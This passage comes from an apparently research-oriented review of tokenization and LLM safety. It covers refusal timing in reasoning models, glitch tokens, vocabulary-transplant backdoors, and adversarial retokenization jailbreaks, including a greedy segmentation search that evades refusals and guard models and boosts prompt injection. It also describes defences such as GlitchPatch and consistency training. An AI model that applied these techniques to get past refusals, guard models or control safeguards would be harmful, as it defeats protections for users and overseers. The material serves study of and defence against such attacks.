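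In a DeepSeek model, the first version of Any-Depth Alignment, which inserts the header, often failed to produce a refusal, but the probe version still flagged nearly every harmful answer. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognizing harm is separate from refusing. The defence also depends on the software inserting real control tokens, which is different from users forging them in ordinary text.

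### What changes when a model reasons first

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their answer, so whether they refuse or comply can still be decided after the template ends. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point where this is decided in four open reasoning models. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and five answers for each chain. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

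For many prompts, the outcome depended on which chain of reasoning the model wrote, so it was not settled before the reasoning began. These prompts came close to a pattern in which all answers after one chain score 0 and all answers after another score 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 for the prompt but 0 for each chain. Fixing the chain made the outcome much more predictable in all four models, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation fell to 0.003. Other prompts led to a refusal every time. For those, the decision may have been made at the template boundary, or the reasoning may always have arrived at the same result.

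To find out when the outcome was settled, they took 32 prompts for each model whose outcomes depended strongly on the chain of thought. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome gradually became clearer. In a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1, the first sentence was often enough to settle the outcome.

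For one request for help with a crime, the Llama model complied almost every time (an average score of 0.98) when its reasoning began as if it were working on the problem itself. It refused every time when the reasoning began by noting that someone was asking for this information. The same openings had similar effects in a Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13. But another opening in the first style scored only 0.18 in the Llama model, so the framing didn't always predict compliance. In these cases the critical point was the first words of the reasoning rather than the first words of the answer.

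Removing a refusal direction still works on reasoning models, but less reliably than on models that don't reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one version of the direction from the template tokens and another from the chain of thought. Removing a direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. By comparison, most non-reasoning models lost about a point in Arditi and colleagues' tests.

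Training may explain why refusals were more gradual in GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to reason about safety rules, while the DeepSeek models only learned to imitate another model's reasoning. They may have picked up its typical openings without the deliberation that followed. But GPT-OSS-20B is more than twice the size of the Llama model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

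## What are glitch tokens, and how much harm do they do?

The tokens of a chat template appear in every conversation, so a model gets plenty of practice with them. Most glitch tokens are the opposite: vocabulary entries that the model rarely or never met in training and mishandles when they turn up in a prompt. Cooper and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described them as a previously undocumented way for GPT-2 and GPT-3 to fail. (Jessica Cooper published as Jessica Rumbelow at the time.)

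Cooper and Watkins found the tokens by accident, after sorting a GPT model's embeddings into clusters and looking at the tokens nearest to the centre of each one. The same strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", often as the nearest token to a cluster they didn't belong to. Many of their embeddings lay close to the average of all the embeddings. Cooper and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that these vectors were unusually short. Prompts containing the strings produced odd behaviour. The model reliably insulted Watkins, and many of the tokens made GPT-3's answers vary at temperature 0, where it should give the same answer every time.

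A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, tested how well three models could repeat 85 glitch tokens. All three repeated them noticeably less accurately than English words or random strings of letters and digits. GPT-2 XL lost much less accuracy than GPT-J, although GPT-J has four times as many parameters.

### Borrowed vocabularies and leftover fragments

GPT-J's developers had reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained the model on different text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that this is the main reason, apart from a large vocabulary, why a model ends up with many under-trained tokens. Their results for two tokenizers show the pattern:

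| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 |

GPT-NeoX did best because its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token for GPT-J but not for GPT-2.

A string can get its own token if it is common in the tokenizer's sample, even if it is rare on the web. Many of the strange tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are Reddit usernames or parts of them. One of these, " davidjl", is also in GPT-4's vocabulary, and GPT-4 read it as "jndl" or "JDL" when asked to repeat it. Willison (2023) suggests that it comes from a user with 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together. Land and Bartolo traced several odd tokens to single documents in StarCoder2, a model for computer code whose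 developers published the tokenizer's sample. One document, a list of solutions to a word game sorted by dialect, gave the vocabulary a token for "Ostschwizertütsch", a variety of Swiss German.

The other main cause is that BPE leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary, such as "rastructure" in Qwen's and " TheNitrome" in GPT-2's. The text " TheNitrome" almost always ends up inside the longer token " TheNitromeFan". The model receives such a fragment only when someone writes it without its usual beginning or ending, which can happen by mistake. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked an older OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the tokenizer produced "Nit" + "rome" and the model answered correctly. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became one token, and the model talked about curry.

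Some untrained tokens can't cause trouble this way, because no text produces them. The vocabulary of Cohere's Command R models contains over 1,400 emoji tokens that the tokenizer never uses. Other untrained tokens stand for single bytes that don't occur in valid text.

### Finding them in the embedding table

When a token appears in the text, training adjusts its input embedding to improve the model's predictions. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step. Under weight decay, the embedding of a token that never appears only shrinks. If weight decay removes 0.01% of the vector at each step, about 0.7% of its original length (0.9999^50,000) is left after 50,000 steps. Land and Bartolo therefore look for very short input embeddings.

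This doesn't work for GPT-2 and other models that use the same table for input and output. In the output role, every entry gets adjusted at every step, because the model has to learn which tokens *not* to predict. Tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed the same way. Land and Bartolo take some entries that are certainly unused, average their output vectors to get a reference u, and compute the cosine distance of every other entry e from it:

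distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

A token whose vector points in the same direction as u has a distance of 0 and is probably untrained. A token whose vector is perpendicular to u has a distance of 1.

The two roles also explain the peculiar way glitch tokens fail. According to a comment under Cooper and Watkins's post, the model receives a vector it has never learned to interpret, and it has also learned never to write that token. It can't copy the token either, since it never had to do so in training.

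To confirm a candidate, Land and Bartolo use several prompts that ask the model to repeat the token. If the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more, they count it as under-trained. They test only the 2% of the vocabulary with the most suspicious embeddings. This shortcut misses few cases in OLMo, where it found 175 under-trained tokens and testing the whole vocabulary found 191. Because OLMo's training data is public, they could also check the embedding measures against how often each token occurred in training. The measures track that frequency across tokens that occurred anywhere from never to billions of times.

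Li and colleagues instead test a model's behaviour by asking it to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They call the token a glitch token if the model fails any of these tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens across the vocabularies of seven models, or 4.3% of the entries. Glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so their tool GlitchHunter saves time by searching for clusters. Up to 99.44% of the tokens it flags are glitch tokens by their test, but on average it finds only 63.20% of all glitch tokens.

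### From half a percent to a sixth of the vocabulary

Estimates of how common glitch tokens are differ by a factor of 40. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, or 0.4% of the vocabulary, and typically between 0.1% and 1% in other models. Tang and colleagues found 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Their paper *GlitchPatch* applies the three behavioural tests to every entry and also gives the counts for narrower definitions:

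| A glitch token is one that fails ... | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| repetition | 9.1% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| repetition or spelling | 12.9% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| repetition, spelling or length | 17.2% | 12.4% | 11.9% |

Dropping the length and spelling tests roughly halves the figure for Llama 3.1 8B, but it is still 21 times as high as Land and Bartolo's. Most of that gap is probably due to Land and Bartolo's stricter criteria. Tang and colleagues count a token if the model gets even one answer wrong by a single byte. Land and Bartolo count it only if the model is almost unable to write it under every prompt, and they exclude fragments of characters.

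The wider definition also counts failures that don't come from gaps in training. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, yet the larger one fails on 6,148 fewer tokens, which may be because it is better at spelling and counting. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length test, so the failures must depend on the particular token. That is true, but a long token can be hard to count without being under-trained. The sixth of Llama's vocabulary classed as glitch tokens is mostly words the model misspells or miscounts, with only a few hundred entries like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

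### Do the newest models still have them?

Changing the tokenizer removes a model's old glitch tokens but can add new ones. Land and Bartolo found that all of OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens they had identified in other models with the same vocabulary. GPT-4o's new vocabulary includes under-trained phrases apparently from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. Land and Bartolo also confirmed a few glitch tokens in Claude 2.1, which were fragments of names from scientific software, but none of these caused glitches in Claude 3. Willison (2025) reported on similar tests of DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1. When asked to repeat " Nameeee", the models responded as if it were an emoji or a mathematical expression.

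The 2026 evidence from open models is solid. Tang and colleagues tested the full vocabularies of Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7, and each had a glitch rate of at least 11% by the widest definition. They also write that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the reports they cite for these two models don't show it.

The one for GPT-6 is a user's bug report about a reply that repeated a token endlessly. Models also do this with ordinary words. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user describes Claude Opus 4.6 repeating "are" about a thousand times while it reasoned. A reply in the thread calls this a known issue that had also occurred with other companies' models. A loop is therefore evidence of a glitch token only if someone shows that a particular rare token triggers it.

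The report on Claude Opus 5 concerns a different failure. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), by a user called Hruss, describes a short message that introduces some text but ends after a divider. Claude often wrote the missing text instead of asking for it, as if it were still completing the user's message. The trigger contains only common words. One other user saw the behaviour about 70% of the time, while another couldn't reproduce it in over 30 attempts in Claude's own app. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes 649 test messages made up of punctuation and relays a similar explanation, that the model treats the user's turn as unfinished. If so, the failure comes from how the model interprets the boundary between speakers rather than from an untrained embedding.

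### What the embeddings give away

A company that publishes a model's weights but not its training data still reveals roughly what that data contained. The vocabulary shows which strings were frequent in the tokenizer's sample. The embeddings show which of those strings also appeared in the model's own training data, because a token that never occurred keeps a characteristic vector. Together, they can show whether the data included text from a particular kind of website, for example, because a phrase with its own token and a well-trained embedding was almost certainly in the data.

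In a 2025 LessWrong post, Lennart Finke used this approach on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Tang and colleagues cite the post as evidence of glitch tokens in GPT-5. Finke concluded that the training text behind OpenAI's models had included phrases from adult websites, which OpenAI's description of the data doesn't mention. The method identifies strings but not the documents that contained them, so it can't show whether a phrase came from its original website or from a copy elsewhere, such as a list of spam terms.

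Glitch tokens can also reveal which model a closed model was built on, since it inherits them from that model. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* matched several of OpenAI's instruction-following models to their base models by comparing their odd responses to the tokens Cooper and Watkins had found. Land and Bartolo found that one of Mistral's commercial models couldn't repeat strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which supports earlier indications that Mistral had built it on Llama 2. The tokenizer alone can also be a privacy risk. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2026) study attacks that use a tokenizer to infer what data it was trained on.

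### Do they make models unsafe?

Researchers have long suspected that glitch tokens can help an attacker. Land and Bartolo write that the tokens could push a model outside the range of its training and so bypass its safeguards, but they didn't test this. The developers of garak, an open-source program that scans language models for security flaws, seem to consider the risk minor. Garak's glitch-token tests are off by default, and its documentation mentions no harm beyond less stable performance.

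The highest measured figure is an average unsafe rate of 96.36%, which Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found before applying their repair. They describe the work in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, an earlier paper by some of the *GlitchPatch* team. They report that glitch tokens readily get models to produce unsafe output and affect commercial moderation systems too, and that the same tokens work across model families. They informed nine AI providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

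The *GlitchPatch* experiment used the same approach but found a much lower rate. Tang and colleagues put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and had GPT-5.6 Terra judge the answers. On average, 23.4% of the answers were unsafe, with rates from 17.3% for Llama 3.1 70B to 30.9% for an old Mistral model. An attacker would pick the most effective tokens rather than random ones, so the true risk may lie between the two studies' rates.

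The second experiment has no control that sends the models the same requests without a glitch token, so some of the 23.4% may be requests that these models would have answered anyway. Another useful control would insert an ordinary but irrelevant word to test whether any distraction has the same effect.

However, the repair works as a partial control. GlitchPatch replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, so the text of the request doesn't change. This change alone reduced the unsafe rate from 23.4% to 6.1%, which is fairly good evidence that the glitch tokens caused most of the unsafe answers.

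Why they do so is unclear. Making more tokens readable doesn't always prevent more unsafe answers, which is evidence against the idea that models answer unsafely because they can't read the token. Of two other repairs, GlitchCleaner fixed 70.7% of glitch tokens and left an unsafe rate of 15.6%, while GlitchEdit fixed only 58.4% and left 8.8%. Tang and colleagues explain that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly. The experiments measured only the models' answers, so they don't show whether a glitch token weakens the refusal direction, draws attention away from the request or does something else. Researchers have not identified a circuit behind this attack, although they have identified one for adversarial suffixes.

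### Wrong names and broken code

For most users, glitch tokens are more likely to cause misread text than unsafe answers. A typical case is "fortawesome", a string associated with web icons. In Tang and colleagues' example, the model correctly describes an icon library when the name contains a space, but without the space it describes a game about building forts.

They tested this kind of error with 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models. Each model had to answer a question about something whose name contained the token, copy a sentence exactly, and complete code that used the string as an identifier. For 70.7% of the tokens, the model failed at least one of the three tasks. GlitchPatch's replacement raised accuracy on questions from 43.7% to 69.3%, on copying from 39.5% to 65.7%, and on code from 52.6% to 68.3%. A model that silently changes an identifier can break a program, and one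 that miscopies a product code can make a database lookup fail.

These inputs are deliberately difficult, since each contains a glitch token that matters for the answer. Ordinary inputs rarely contain glitch tokens. In four standard benchmarks run on ten models, 1.9% of the questions contained one even by the wide definition, though the share was 7.6% for a set of programming problems. When GlitchPatch changed the input for 489 questions, five wrong answers became right and two right answers became wrong, so glitch tokens had almost no effect on these scores.

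### Rare tokens as backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. An attacker usually builds one into a model by tampering with its training data or weights. A rare token would make a convenient trigger because normal text almost never contains it, so the behaviour is unlikely to appear by accident and ordinary training does little to overwrite it. Planting a backdoor requires far more access to the model than typing an existing glitch token.

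*The Trojan in the Vocabulary* describes a variant that requires no training. Developers sometimes give a base model the vocabulary of another model, the donor. The base model has no embeddings for the new tokens, so a common method expresses each one as a mixture of tokens that both vocabularies share, then applies the same mixture to the base model's embeddings. An attacker can add to the donor a "breaker token" whose mixture is harmless there but produces a powerful vector in the base model. After the transplant, the base model writes this token repeatedly, which ruins its output. The donor still works normally, so testing it doesn't reveal the attack, and the sabotage can survive later fine-tuning.

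This shows that a single vocabulary entry can carry an attack from one model to another. But the damage is garbled output, which people would notice quickly. It doesn't show that an attacker can use a rare token to get harmful answers from a model on demand, and it has little to do with ordinary glitch tokens, which nobody planted.

### Why deleting the merge backfires

The obvious repair for a glitch token is to stop the tokenizer from producing it. In BPE, that means deleting the last merge that builds it, so that the model receives two shorter and presumably better-known tokens. Tang and colleagues did this for all the glitch tokens of Llama 3.1 8B at once, and the number of glitch tokens went up:

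22,026 − 8,110 repaired + 10,336 newly broken = 24,252

The deletion raised the share of the vocabulary affected from 17.17% to 18.91% in Llama and from 11.86% to 12.74% in Qwen3.8-27B. This happened because many glitch tokens are also intermediate steps in building normal ones, as "rastructure" is for "Infrastructure". Without that step, the tokenizer splits the common word into three, and the model fails the tests on it. The deletion repaired 36.8% of Llama's glitch tokens and broke only 9.7% of its normal ones, but Llama has almost five times as many normal tokens, so more tokens were broken than repaired. Deleting earlier merges as well broke even more normal tokens.

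Other methods change the model instead of the tokenizer. GlitchProber (2024) monitors activations in the middle layers while the model runs and corrects those that look abnormal. GlitchEdit mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal tokens nearby. GlitchCleaner (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that becomes active only when a glitch token appears.

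GlitchPatch works between the tokenizer and the model. The tokenizer runs as usual, so "Infrastructure" remains one token. If the output contains a glitch token, GlitchPatch looks it up in a table and replaces it with normal tokens that spell the same string. This relies on models' ability to read text tokenized in unusual ways.

The best replacement is different for each token, so the program has to search for it in advance. It lists the possible sequences, uses a quick score to narrow them down to eight, and tries those on 12 test prompts. Each sequence gets the score

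U = (failed tests it fixes) / 12 − 2 × (passed tests it breaks) / (tests passed before) − 0.02 × (tokens added) / 8

Suppose a model passes 4 of the 12 tests with the original token. A replacement that adds two tokens and fixes 6 of the failed tests scores 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. If it also makes the model fail one of the 4 tests it used to pass, it loses 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 and scores −0.005. The program accepts only replacements that score above 0.05 and then pass a separate set of tests.

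The next table compares the four methods. The fix rates and delays are averages over ten models, and the unsafe rates come from the experiment with harmful requests.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Unsafe answers | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | nothing | 0% | 23.4% | none |
| GlitchProber | activations | 24.6% | 21.2% | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings | 58.4% | 8.8% | none |
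| GlitchCleaner | adapter weights | 70.7% | 15.6% | about 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | input tokens | 85.1% | 6.1% | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch's own developers made the comparison, and *GlitchProber* reports a higher repair rate for its rival method than they do, at 50.06% in its own tests. The 85.1% may also slightly overstate GlitchPatch's success, because splitting a word into shorter tokens could make it easier to spell and count whether or not the original token was under-trained. This can't explain most of the result, since the fix rate is still 82.2% on the repetition test alone.

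GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because it is designed never to change their numbers. The more informative result is how much the choice of replacement for each glitch token matters. Always swapping a glitch token for the two pieces it was merged from, without changing the tokenizer's rules, fixed only 38% to 44% of these tokens in the three models tested.

About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens have no replacement, because no sequence of normal tokens spells the same string within the length limit. Many of these are single characters or bytes. The replacement table also works for only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild it whenever they change the weights. For the models tested, that took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs.

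## Can the same text, cut differently, get past a model's refusals?

GlitchPatch relies on a model's ability to read text cut in unusual ways. An attacker can exploit the same ability by retokenizing a harmful request, which means cutting the same text into a different, valid sequence of tokens. The model may still read the request correctly but no longer refuse it.

### How well models read retokenized text

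Zheng and colleagues tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with the prompts cut in two unusual ways. They either split the canonical tokens further at random or split the text into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
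| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

On a set of difficult science questions, random splits lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy only from 86.4% to 84.6%, but OLMo 2's from 77.0% to 39.6%. Unusual splits can also improve accuracy. When Llama 3.1 received text one character at a time, its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code.

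Detokenization in the early layers helps explain how a model can read the pieces, but a model that can read them may still answer badly. Base models, which haven't been trained on example conversations, replied to character-level prompts with near-gibberish. Asked for a recipe to cook for guests, one wrote about "haviin gauests at your hoome". Zheng and colleagues suggest that models mistake the unusual cuts for misspellings, and that base models continue in the same style. They tested this on the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1. Both models could repeat a retokenized word more than 90% of the time. But when given a real typo and a correctly spelled word in unusual pieces, they did little better than chance at picking out the misspelled one.

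Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, teaches it to reply fluently even when the user's message looks badly spelled. The chat template matters for this, presumably because it separates the message from the reply. When Zheng and colleagues tuned a small Llama model without the template, the share of common English words in its answers to character-level prompts dropped from 79% to 7%.

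Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo 2 7B through its training. During pretraining, the model's internal vectors for retokenized prompts moved closer to those for the same prompts tokenized normally, in every layer they report except the last. The model's success on retokenized coding problems rose sharply with instruction tuning, but its success on normally tokenized problems also rose. Much of the improvement on retokenized problems may therefore come from better coding ability.

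Most of this evidence is from English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found that random retokenization lowered performance by an average of 23.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 9.9% in Gemma 3 12B. Performance fell more in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi measured accuracy but not refusals, so it's unclear whether an attacker would do better or worse in those languages, because a model that refuses less may also understand less of the request.

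### Searching for cuts that work

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues looked for segmentations that a model understands but doesn't refuse. They measured a segmentation's distance from the canonical one by counting the tokens that must be inserted to convert the canonical one into it, with deletions free. For example, turning "p" + "enguin" into "peng" + "uin" takes two insertions, for a distance of 2. Splitting the word into its seven letters gives a distance of 6, because the "p" is already there. On a small quiz, the accuracy of three models declined smoothly as distance increased, so segmentations close to the canonical one kept most of the meaning.

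Even a short request has too many segmentations to test them all, so Geh and colleagues use a greedy search. They pick a compliant opening for the answer. Then they compute the probability the model gives that opening under each segmentation at distance 2 from the current one, move to the segmentation with the highest probability, and repeat. The number of candidates at each step grows at most with the square of the number of tokens, and a series of such steps can reach any segmentation. The search can still miss the best segmentation because it only looks one step ahead.

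They tried the attack on small versions of Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers that complied and were useful. The table gives average scores on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. GCG adds an adversarial suffix, and AutoDAN adds text before and after the request.

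| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (canonical tokenization) | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Adversarial tokenization | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| AutoDAN + adversarial tokenization | 0.099 | 0.390 | 0.670 |

Llama 3's score rose twelvefold, although the text of the requests didn't change. The score averages full and partial answers, so 0.275 doesn't mean that the attack worked on 27.5% of requests. Adversarial tokenization was the strongest of these attacks only on Llama 3, where combining it with AutoDAN made it weaker. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training had covered known jailbreaks, intentionally or not, so adding AutoDAN may have made the request easier to recognize. On OLMo 2, the combination was far stronger than either attack alone.

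The same segmentations also got more requests past guard models. LlamaGuard, which shares Llama 3's tokenizer, missed 3.27% of the AdvBench requests in their canonical form and 16.15% of the retokenized ones. On a smaller set of requests called Masterkey, its miss rate rose from 33.33% to 55.56%. ShieldGemma already missed more than half of the AdvBench requests in their canonical form, and retokenization raised its miss rate from 53.27% to 63.27%. Geh and colleagues had searched for segmentations that worked on the chat models and reused them on the guards. Searching for segmentations that work on both the chat model and the guard might find ones that evade the guard more often.

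The third experiment tested prompt injection. A user sends a harmless request, and an attacker who sits between the user and the model appends an instruction to be offensive. The user's part keeps its canonical tokenization, and the attacker chooses how to split the rest into tokens. Across 440 combinations of request, injected instruction and target response, the attack consistently succeeded more often with adversarial tokenization than with canonical tokenization. The scoring was rough because it checked for an exact insult, and models often censored or misspelled the word.

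### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call this kind of failure mismatched generalization. Pretraining text is far more varied than safety training text, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never covers. Their main example is Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into what looks like random letters and digits. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read Base64 during pretraining, and it answered encoded versions of requests it was trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues think the safety training probably contained no such inputs, but they couldn't check.

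Retokenization is a cleaner test of the idea than Base64, which makes the text itself unusual and requires the model to decode it. Retokenization leaves the text unchanged and makes only the token numbers unfamiliar. Pretraining gives models some ability to read such sequences, but safety training is a much smaller adjustment and uses the canonical tokenization.

Geh and colleagues used one request, about malware, to show how a model can understand a request without refusing it. They sampled 16 segmentations at each distance from the canonical one, and 32 answers to each segmentation. The canonical form tended to get the lowest scores. As the distance grew, Llama 3's scores rose and then fell, perhaps because the model no longer understood the request well enough to give a useful answer. OLMo 2's scores generally kept rising. A single request is weak evidence for the exact shape of these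 curves, but mismatched generalization does predict the general pattern.

If safety training covers only familiar kinds of input, combining several unusual features should make an attack stronger. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests this idea by combining attack techniques that a model can resist individually. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob found a large effect of this kind in OLMo 2 7B. A jailbreak that wraps the request in other text succeeded 12% of the time alone and 68% with a search for adversarial cuts. Putting the start of a compliant answer in the user's message never worked alone, but worked 86% of the time with the search.

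### Who can choose the token numbers?

This attack requires sending token numbers to the model. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and so can users of a service that accepts token numbers as input. An ordinary chat window or text-only interface blocks the attack, because the service tokenizes the text itself and always produces the canonical segmentation.

Geh and colleagues' search also needs the model's output probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. But an attacker may not need a search. When Wolf and colleagues cut harmful requests at random, adding 21 to 40 tokens, OLMo 2 gave an unsafe answer in 22.8% of attempts. The search got unsafe answers to 40.0% of requests, and the canonical versions got none. A service that accepts token numbers but hides its probabilities is therefore still at risk.

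The attack adds little for open models, since someone with the weights can already remove the refusal direction instead. The guard-model and injection experiments also assume unusual access. A guard that receives the text and tokenizes it again discards the attacker's cuts. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page can't choose its cuts either, because the software that fetches the page will tokenize it normally.

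A service that wants to keep accepting token numbers can convert them to text and tokenize the text again. This discards the attacker's cuts, but it can also change legitimate input. Different tokens sometimes stand for the same string, as tokens 330 and 235317 do in Gemma 2, so the model may receive a different token from the one the user sent. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 pairs of tokens that share a string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. Llama 3 has more of these pairs than tokens, so some strings must belong to many tokens. Many of these tokens are probably fragments of characters, which all decode to the same placeholder symbol.

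Re-encoding also undoes useful cuts, such as grouping digits from the right or replacing a glitch token, unless the service makes them afterwards. Anyone who runs an open model can skip re-encoding, and it doesn't protect against attacks that change the text.

Some defences retokenize prompts. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work that cut prompts at random to break up adversarial suffixes. Their results suggest this could backfire if the cuts are deep, since random cuts alone made OLMo 2 answer harmful requests. GlitchPatch is less likely to have this problem because it leaves most of the prompt in its canonical form.

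### Retokenize the prompt but not the answer

Another defence is to train the model to behave the same way however someone splits the prompt into tokens. The model's answers should still use the canonical tokenization. Wolf and colleagues prove why this matters.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "penguin". If the training data always cuts it as "p" + "enguin", a perfect model can give that sequence a probability of 1 and have no loss (the penalty that training tries to minimize). If the data uses "peng" + "uin" half of the time, the best the model can do is give each version a probability of 1/2. Its loss is then −ln(1/2) = 0.69, even though it is certain of the word. In general,

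lowest possible loss = H(answer text | prompt text) + H(cuts | answer text)

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The second term is the cost of guessing how the training program happened to cut the answer. It is zero when the answer is always canonical.

Cutting the prompt at random adds no such term, because the model doesn't have to predict the prompt. It doesn't change the first term either. The cuts don't depend on the answer, and any segmentation contains the full text of the prompt, so a retokenized prompt has exactly as much information about the answer as the canonical one. The best possible model therefore stays the same. Normal training never determines what this model should do with the other segmentations.

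The proof is about the best possible model, so it doesn't guarantee that a short training run will leave other abilities intact. But its prediction about answers held in practice. When Wolf and colleagues heavily retokenized both prompts and answers in training, OLMo 2 resisted the attack well but began to write non-canonical tokens, at a rate of 42% in the most heavily retokenized version. When they retokenized only the prompts, the rate stayed below 0.1%.

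### Consistency training

In consistency training, Wolf and colleagues give a frozen copy of the model the canonical prompt and train a second copy to behave the same way on retokenized versions of that prompt. One variant matches the two copies' next-token probabilities along an answer of up to 128 tokens. Another matches their residual streams in every layer at the last token before the answer. Neither variant requires anyone to label prompts as harmful or write example refusals.

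For each prompt, the program samples eight random segmentations, which are on average 3.6 times as long as the canonical one. It measures how far the second copy's behaviour departs from the frozen copy's on each, and trains on

loss = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3

Here d₀ is the difference on the canonical prompt, and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest differences among the eight retokenized versions. Including d₀ keeps the model's normal behaviour from drifting. Using only the two largest differences from the retokenized versions saves computing time and did not detectably change the model's resistance.

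They then searched for new adversarial cuts against each trained model, using 200 harmful requests that weren't in the training data. The next table shows the results for OLMo 2 7B. The last column gives the share of requests the model refused in a test of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Self-imitation on canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
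| Fine-tuning on set answers and refusals, retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency, matching probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency, matching residual streams | 3.8% | 6.4% |

Both kinds of consistency training cut attack success to a tenth or less of its original level without making the model noticeably more cautious. Fine-tuning on set answers worked equally well against the attack, but it had a high refusal rate and reduced accuracy on general benchmarks more than consistency training did. The high refusal rate may be partly due to chance, since two more training runs gave rates of 9.2% and 11.0%.

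The absolute rates depend on the judge. The original 40.0%, based on Llama Guard 3's judgments, is probably too high. A person agreed with about 70% of its unsafe labels in a sample of 56, and a second automatic judge gave lower rates for every model. But the second judge also found far fewer successful attacks after consistency training, so the improvement is real.

The training data has to include both harmful and harmless prompts. When Wolf and colleagues used only harmless ones, attack success fell only to 31.5%, even though the training had removed about three quarters of the difference between the model's final-layer vectors for retokenized and canonical harmful prompts. The model evidently processed the retokenized requests more normally but still failed to refuse many of them, as mismatched generalization would predict. A model trained only on harmful prompts refused 46.5% of ordinary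 harmless instructions.

The training segmentations also need to split the text much more finely than the canonical ones do. When they had only 1.28 times as many tokens, attack success was still 16.5%. Adding more segmentations of the same prompts can't replace new prompts, at least for the variant that matches probabilities. In Llama 3.2 3B, the attack succeeded 2.2% of the time after training on the full set of prompts, but 20.6% of the time after training on an eighth of the prompts with eight times as many segmentations of each. Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model more vulnerable. Training OLMo 2 on harmless, canonically segmented instructions raised attack success from 40.0% to 50.0%.

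Wolf and colleagues link the attack to a weaker refusal signal in OLMo 2's activations, but they don't identify the attention heads or MLP blocks that weaken it.

### What the training costs, and what else it protects against

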